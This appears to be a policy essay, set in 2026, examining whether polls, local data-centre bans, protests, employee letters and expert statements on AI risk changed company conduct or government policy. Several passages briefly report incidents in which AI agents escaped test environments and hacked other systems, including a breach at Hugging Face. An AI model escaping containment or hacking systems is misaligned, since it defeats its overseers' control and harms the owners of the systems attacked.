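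CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet they were also optimistic about what AI could do for science.

Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) estimates from a survey of 2,444 adults that 51% would support a temporary pause on some types of AI development and 25% would oppose it. In a second survey, of 2,407 adults, 59% agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

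### Why these polls do not add up to a trend

Differences between such figures are more likely to come from how the pollsters recruited people and what answers they offered than from changes in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63% for February 2026. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% thought the pace was too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The September figure was 64%. If these polls were comparable, concern would have risen by eight points and then fallen by seven, even though OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face in between.

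Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. The published figures show little change in opinion between February and September. But if you leave out Pew's unsure respondents, 75% of the rest thought AI was advancing too quickly, and concern seems to have fallen by about ten points. It is unclear from the two polls which comparison is right.

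Support for a pause is just as hard to track. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Support was well below that in 2023, at 51%, but the earlier question was about a temporary pause on some types of development, and a fifth of respondents were neutral. The institute also campaigns for restrictions of this kind.

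In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). The poll offered only these two choices, which can produce a higher number than also letting people answer that the current pace is about right.

Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated its questions in April 2025 and March 2026, and the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. Americans seem to have become more critical of AI, but none of these questions was about the speed of its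 development. Quinnipiac University did separately ask whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 51% said it was, but anyone who had always expected rapid progress, and feared it, would have answered no.

### Opinion and votes

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote, buy, work or protest, which can differ widely from what they say when asked about it. In the 2023 surveys, most people agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 68% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little, or not at all, about AI's negative effects. The most common reason for disagreeing with the extinction statement was that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more.

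By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI was far more prominent, but most people still voted on other issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so it was large enough to detect a substantial group of voters who put AI first. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's pre-election poll.

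Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. These were guesses about voters, but a member of Congress whose advisers believe them has little reason to take on the AI industry.

The staffers may have underestimated the effect of data centres, the large computer facilities where companies train and run AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Both can be true because a voter can weigh many issues but name only one as the most important.

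Large majorities also opposed building a data centre in their own community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Most Republican voters opposed a local data centre too, but they still voted mainly for Republicans because the issue mattered less to them than party loyalty.

Candidates thought that holding technology companies to account could win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on this theme, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, points out that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, so the advertisements are reasonable evidence of what campaign staff believed would work. But most of them linked technology companies to the cost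 of living or to corruption, and only some warned about the dangers of AI.

Estimates of the money involved differ widely. Tech Oversight cites about $60 million for technology and AI, while the climate group Climate Power counts $311 million spent in 137 races on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The larger figure may include the full cost of advertisements that mention data centres only in passing. Climate Power also published an exit poll in which voters in contested districts preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points. The group said neither party had led on the issue in August.

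A few candidates campaigned on AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he called AI the most important issue before the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. His victory shows that a candidate can win while holding these positions, but they may not be why he won. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that statewide campaigns rarely depend on one issue.

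### Opposition to data centres

The local votes on data centres are better evidence, because people voted on a single question. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters favoured restrictions or bans in all but one of 41 local contests. Ohio held 21 of the contests. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned data centres outright. Ruddock reports that several of the Ohio measures passed with around 70% of the vote or more.

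These votes affect companies directly because some rejected a project that a company had already proposed, and others barred future projects from a town. Ruddock also describes state officials who could extend the effect. Democrats won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities for the first time since 1996, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction. They have not yet taken office, so it is too early to know how much they will do.

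A local ban also avoids the problem of trust between rivals. Neither OpenAI nor Google can build in a town that has banned data centres, so no developer loses ground to a competitor by complying. If enough places refused, the shortage of computing power could slow all American developers at once. But 41 small contests are far too few to do that, and a company that fails to get permission in one town can apply in another. Ohio alone already has more than 200 operating data centres.

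Most opponents also want something different from what the signers of the AI letters want. Trapnell lists concerns about water, electricity, noise and land. A company could address many of these concerns by paying for its own power supply and building somewhere remote. Climate Power, for example, wants technology companies to pay for the power and grid equipment they need, use new clean energy and give communities a say. A developer could do all of this and still train its next model on schedule. Similarly, when governments moved their nuclear tests underground in 1963, the public worried less, although testing continued.

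### Money and street protest

AI companies and their investors also try to influence voters, partly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

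AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, who ran in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending did not produce a friendlier nominee. In the general election, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

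Curi found that most of the advertisements from both networks avoided the subject of AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the committees changed tactics after a backlash from both parties, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. So public hostility changed how people in the industry campaigned, but nobody has linked it to a change in what a company built.

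Protest groups make larger demands with less bargaining power. PauseAI, which a Dutch software entrepreneur founded in 2023, organises volunteers in several countries to demonstrate for an international halt to the most dangerous training runs. ControlAI, based in London, focuses on persuading legislators, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Smaller groups have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and in September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

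Protests at AI companies have usually been small. In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind in London because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety report it had promised. Google had published a report some weeks after the release but before the protest, so the protest cannot have prompted its publication. It may have made Google keener to avoid another late report, which would be a real but modest gain, though journalists and members of parliament also complained, some before the protest and some after. No public record links a street protest to a delay in a model's release.

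Such groups might still matter by influencing legislators or by making other campaigners look moderate. But companies can ignore a few dozen protesters more easily than a town council that refuses planning permission or a team of employees that stops working.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Companies depend on their scarce researchers in a way they do not depend on protesters. The clearest example, though unrelated to slowing AI, came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the company reinstated him. Many of the employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of shares. Employees can overrule the people in charge if nearly all of them threaten to leave, but they are most likely to unite when their beliefs and financial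 interests favor the same outcome.

Staff at Google had won a different kind of dispute five years earlier. In 2018, employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI Principles, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In the principles, Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms.

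The link between the protest and the decision is unusually clear. Google had wanted the work, but its staff objected publicly, and within months managers told them that the company would not renew the contract. Google did give something up, although Maven was a small contract for a company of its size and its new principles still allowed other military work. As with pacing, one company's restraint achieved less because others were willing to take its place, and the drone programme continued with other contractors.

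In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, about six and a half years after making it. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Nothing outside the company bound Google to the pledge, so executives could withdraw it once they thought the consequences were acceptable.

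Google probably had less to fear from staff protests by then. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Employees who had seen colleagues lose their jobs had good reason to wait for others to protest first, as the threshold model would predict. But the war in Ukraine and competition with China had also made military work more respectable among technology companies, and Google might have dropped the pledge even if its employees had been more willing to protest.

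### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The same issue arose again at several companies in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label it a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon was also negotiating with OpenAI and Google.

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. When Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, the letter had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees, and about half the signers were anonymous. The total later approached 1,000. The organisers worked for neither company, but they checked that every signer worked for one of them.

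The signers accused the government of playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that its rival would yield. They wrote that this could succeed only "if none of us know where the others stand". They described an assurance game and tried to solve it with common knowledge, more explicitly than the signers of any of the six main statements on AI risk. They also named two specific uses, which made it easy to tell whether a company had complied.

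At first OpenAI seemed to agree with Anthropic, and Altman told staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines. The Pentagon then carried out its threat against Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI maintained that the contract respected both red lines, but critics thought the wording left the Pentagon too much freedom. Altman soon conceded that the company had rushed, and OpenAI added more explicit language on domestic surveillance. Google reached an agreement for classified work later that spring, according to press reports.

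The letter failed in its main aim because the government found another supplier. The employees knew where their colleagues at the rival company stood, but the contracts were up to their executives, who had more to lose from being left out of government work than from several hundred signatures. Few of the signers had threatened to resign. Pressure may have helped improve the wording of OpenAI's contract, but it is hard to credit the staff alone, since some customers were deleting ChatGPT in protest during the same few days.

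### Leaving and staying

A resignation is a stronger signal than a signature because the person gives up a salary and a role in important research. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he thought Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible developer. He said OpenAI had not taken in the "civilizational stakes". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

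On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. Those who leave stop contributing to work they think is dangerous, and they can speak more freely, as Hinton did after he left Google. These researchers are scarce, and if enough of them left, the developers would slow down whether or not their executives wanted to. Those who stay but have little say over what the company releases may also reassure customers and regulators more than they should.

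The argument for concerned staff to stay at AI companies is that the work would go on without them. Companies might replace a cautious researcher with a less cautious one, and somebody has to test the models and notice when a test goes wrong. Staff can also warn the public about things outsiders never see. If many left, the companies would lose the people most willing to object, and hesitant colleagues wait for those people to object first. The 2026 employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, got attention because its signers still worked at the companies.

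Whether an employee does more good by leaving or staying depends on their job. A specialist who makes models more capable, and would be hard to replace, slows a developer by leaving. Someone who checks models for dangerous behaviour may do more good by staying, provided managers act on the results. If managers repeatedly ignore the results, that person loses little by resigning, and their reasons for resigning would be useful evidence for everyone else.

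It is too soon to measure the effect of the autumn resignations. Several heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown in September, but their employees had asked for help with pacing in July, after the Hugging Face breach, so Coxon's departure was at most one of several causes. The executives' calls also do not mean that development has slowed.

### How long do concessions last?

Staff have had more direct influence on company decisions than street protesters, but mostly over contracts and leadership. There is no public record of staff pressure alone making a frontier developer hold back a model. Google could give up its Maven contract and still compete in AI. Asking a company to delay its best model is a much bigger demand, and colleagues whose shares would lose value may not support it.

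Voluntary concessions also last only while somebody can impose serious consequences on a company for breaking them. Google kept its pledge for years after the protest, then removed it by editing a web page. The Ohio bans are only a month old, but no company can repeal them. Opponents of data centres have so far won less than AI safety campaigners want, but companies will find those gains harder to undo than a voluntary pledge.

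## Have the statements changed what governments do?

Most of the main statements since 2023 ask for something that only governments could deliver. A town can stop a building project by banning data centres, but national governments could regulate the frontier developers themselves. So far the statements have influenced how politicians talk about AI and which policies officials have ready, but new products and security breaches better explain when governments acted. No national government has imposed the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 or the prohibition on superintelligence that it requested in 2025.

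### Britain in 2023

In early 2023, British ministers described AI mainly as an industry they wanted to attract. In November they hosted the first international summit on its dangers.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei |
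| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement, with all three men among the signers |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement in a speech at the Royal Society |
| 1 November | 28 countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration |
| 2 November | Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute |

The extinction statement could have prompted the summit, which Sunak announced eight days later, but officials had probably been thinking about a summit for longer than that. Before the statement came out, Sunak had already discussed risks including "existential threats" with the three company heads at the May meeting, according to the government's account. Ministers funded the taskforce a month before the statement, and at first they presented it largely as a way to build up British AI. It turned to safety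 research after June, when they appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly called for a slower race, to run it.

Sunak's October speech is the best evidence of a link between the statements and government action. He read out the whole sentence, credited it to hundreds of the world's leading experts, and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when the biggest developers themselves warn of such risks. He then announced the institute and proposed an international panel to report on the science. But by then officials had been planning the summit for more than four months, and politicians often look for quotations to support decisions they have already made.

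The main rival explanation is the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) credits that popularity with spreading a once niche worry about existential risk and prompting policymakers around the world to consider regulation. If so, the statements and the summit had a common cause. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI. On the eve of the summit, his technology minister, Michelle Donelan, told a reception at Google DeepMind's London headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on the opportunities.

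The statements' most plausible effect was on the subject of the summit. A government that wanted to look important in AI could have held a meeting about jobs or investment. According to Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, early signals suggested that this summit would be almost entirely about distant harms, and the organisers added more immediate ones late in the process.

The summit's results required little of AI companies. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including those of the United States and China agreed that AI poses short-term and longer-term risks, that its creators are responsible for making it safe, and that countries should work together. They did not try to agree on enforceable limits. Sunak also announced that companies would give governments early access to their models for testing, but Perrigo points out that Sunak had announced much the same thing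 in June and did not explain what was new.

The institute was a more substantial change. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes how the government spent four months building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the most advanced models. The institute would test models before and after release, so that developers were no longer "marking their own homework", but it could not block a release. Sunak said in his October speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind praised the institute in the government's announcement.

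Kak saw the summit as evidence of "complete industry capture" of the debate, meaning that the companies were shaping the rules they would have to follow. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company and fears that AI threatens human survival, was more impressed. He told Perrigo that summits are where "the groundwork gets laid" for policy that governments make elsewhere. The institute kept testing frontier models after Sunak left office, which somewhat supports Leahy's view.

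### California: a veto, a report and a law

The year after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, its campaigning arm helped to sponsor SB 1047, a bill that the state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The state could have taken them to court.

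The experts divided once legislators proposed a specific remedy. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose collection of labelled images helped start the modern boom in AI, warned that it would harm universities and openly released models. LeCun also opposed it. Other researchers wanted much better evidence about the risks before any state passed a far-reaching law.

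Newsom could therefore have cited famous scientists whether he signed or vetoed the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress had also opposed it, so the disagreement among experts was at most one of his reasons.

He then asked Li and two other senior academics to lead a working group on frontier AI. Rishi Bommasani, who has proposed a standing process for scientific consensus on AI policy, was one of the main writers of its report. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version that June. It took no position on any bill, but argued that governments can prepare for some disasters without waiting for one to happen, and gave nuclear weapons as an example.

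Wiener had meanwhile introduced a smaller bill, SB 53. Three weeks after the final report he expanded it, saying he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

| The group's recommendation | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish how they test for and manage risks | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
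| Governments should collect reports of incidents | Developers report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects employees whose job is to manage serious risks |
| Outsiders should be able to check companies' claims | Developers disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but need not use any |
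| Computing power alone should not decide who is covered | Computing power defines a frontier model, but the strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |

This link is better documented than any other in the history of AI statements. The sponsor named his source, the text of the law acknowledges the working group, and the changes came within weeks of the report. But some of these measures predate even the group's first draft. SB 53 already protected whistleblowers in February 2025, and SB 1047 had included safety plans and incident reports. Wiener would probably have tried again to pass such a law without the group.

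The group probably had more influence over which parts of the old bill could return in a form Newsom would sign. SB 53 left out mandatory audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty to hold back an unreasonably risky model, which were the parts that would have cost developers the most. Its highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies that earn billions.

This fits Haas's theory that experts are most influential when a few of them have an official role and an agreed proposal. Open letters on SB 1047 showed Newsom that eminent people disagreed about it, whereas the working group, led partly by someone who had opposed that bill, gave him a single text written at his request.

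New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI. In September 2026, five legislators who had written the strongest state laws, including Wiener, signed *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called that summer's hacks by AI agents "a warning shot to us all" and asked frontier developers to set up a pacing framework immediately, with outsiders to verify it, because the technology was likely to move faster than governments could.

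### The retreat of 2025

Governments' interest in AI safety faded in 2025 while experts continued to issue warnings, which suggests that the warnings were not the main reason for that interest. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the word "safety" does not appear in the statement on AI that the G7 group of rich democracies issued that June. Two years earlier, the same group had produced a code of conduct that covered tests for biological threats and self-replicating models.

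The change was clearest in the United States. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models, and to share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without passing national ones to replace them. Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would no longer work on bias.

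Kraus thinks the Trump administration was a major cause but not the only one. In 2022, for instance, France proposed that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Late in 2023, the year the two best-known warnings appeared, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that companies should regulate such models themselves. France moved away from regulation because it now had a company to protect. The French start-up Mistral had since raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

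The scientists had not changed their minds. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the superintelligence statement followed that October. Neither reversed the retreat. But both institutes survived under new names and continued to test models, so governments kept some of what they had built in 2023 even when their leaders no longer wanted to talk about safety.

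### Washington after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. The following month, as alarm about cyberattacks grew, several companies agreed to let US officials review models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but cancelled a few hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

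The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but it asks officials to design a voluntary system within 60 days. Developers could use the system to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The National Security Agency would run secret tests of the models' hacking abilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

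Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable, which ended public access to both. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration let OpenAI release the model widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the system is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

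The think tank criticizes Trump, but its description of events is hard to dispute. The government decided when the public could use a commercial model, and two companies gave up sales as a result. No consensus statement had achieved anything comparable, and none of the six main ones had proposed export controls.

The timing strongly suggests that Mythos prompted the government's actions. Another law firm, Lewis Brisbois, describes new frontier models as the catalyst for a "notable departure" by the administration in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). The order and the export controls also came before OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face and before AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July.

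A week after the employees' statement, the White House met the leading companies and agreed on the details of the voluntary system. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish them. The June order had already set a deadline of 1 August, so the talks would have happened without the statement or the breach. Both may have made the companies more willing to agree, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) mentions recent incidents as the background to the talks.

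### A president against a slowdown

The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, but Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

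Just over two weeks later, Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and called it "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution, in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). The companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls, but Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would still rely on self-regulation.

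The executives' warnings probably contributed to the agreement, because Trump had shown no interest in one until they spoke out. But it committed him to very little and did not slow anything down. On 3 December the administration and the companies added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the agreement as nonbinding.

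Congress had done less than the president. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy wanted an AI "kill switch", independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for one, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). When AI executives visited the White House that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call,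 2026).

By 4 December lawmakers had three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
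| Who would test the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Could regulators limit the growth of capabilities? | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the employees asked for in July. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which could in effect stop a company from fully automating its AI research. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing.

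The employees' statement came early enough to have had some influence on the bill, but so did the Hugging Face breach, the executives' warnings and an election. No public account from the bill's drafters establishes how much each contributed. Maloy is the bill's only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous work. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a vote, but Trump could still veto the bill.

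### Europe and the United Nations

The case that the pause letter influenced policy is better documented for European law than for Britain or Washington. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote that parts of the letter were alarmist but that they shared its main concern. They promised rules for very powerful general-purpose models and called for a global summit, almost two months before Sunak announced one. The Parliament adopted such rules in June, and a weaker version survived opposition from France, Germany and Italy.

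The letter may have helped to strengthen those rules, but it did not originate the idea, which France had proposed the year before. The members were also writing only five months after the release of ChatGPT, which had made their existing draft look out of date.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Legislators wrote the law granting these powers partly in response to warnings. They had set the August date two years earlier, so neither the employees' statement nor the breach at Hugging Face influenced it. But the breach may determine how the Commission first uses its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned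 to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

The United Nations has no such powers. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week in September when the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face hack, and 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but asked instead for licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous development.

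Guterres went further on 23 November, asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). But he cannot make anyone join. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and a pacing agreement would need most of them.

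### Warnings or incidents?

The reasons politicians give for acting on AI have changed since 2023. To justify acting on extreme risks, Sunak quoted experts because he had no accident to describe. In 2026 the state legislators cited hacks, and the UN's scientists cited Hugging Face. Even campaigners now argue this way. In September a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm asked the Senate for binding standards, and it based its case more on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers than on signatures.

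Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". California, however, passed SB 53 without one. Warner's remark also doesn't specify how bad such a moment would have to be. The breach at Hugging Face did not lead Congress to pass a law within four months, and in September Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year.

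Mythos had a faster effect, although no disaster had occurred. Anthropic's announcement was a kind of warning about what its model could do. But officials could test the model themselves, and it threatened government computers, which they already had a duty to protect. By contrast, acting on the extinction statement meant trusting experts' judgement about systems that did not yet exist. The events of 2026 suggest that governments respond to harm, but may also respond to a warning when they can check the evidence and have a department responsible for the problem.

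The political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy change suggests how warnings and incidents might work together. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that governments change course when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood is right. Such moments are short, so the proposal usually has to exist beforehand. Advocates spend years refining their ideas and getting officials used to them, then attach them to whatever crisis comes along.

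Much of what governments did in 2026 fits this account. The pause letter had asked for independent audits and shared safety protocols. Britain and the United States then set up institutes to test models, and companies voluntarily agreed to limited safety testing under Biden. When Mythos alarmed the White House, officials could expand a practice that they and the companies already knew. Outside audits, which SB 53 had left out, were promised to Trump a year later. The draft SAFE AI Act now adds limits on the growth of capabilities, which would have been much harder to write into a bill without the previous three years of discussion.

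But it is hard to prove that these ideas came from the statements. Governments have long tested medicines and aircraft before allowing their use, and the pause letter's case for independent review came from OpenAI. Officials might have thought of testing AI models without any letter. And export controls, the most forceful measure of 2026, came from trade and security law.

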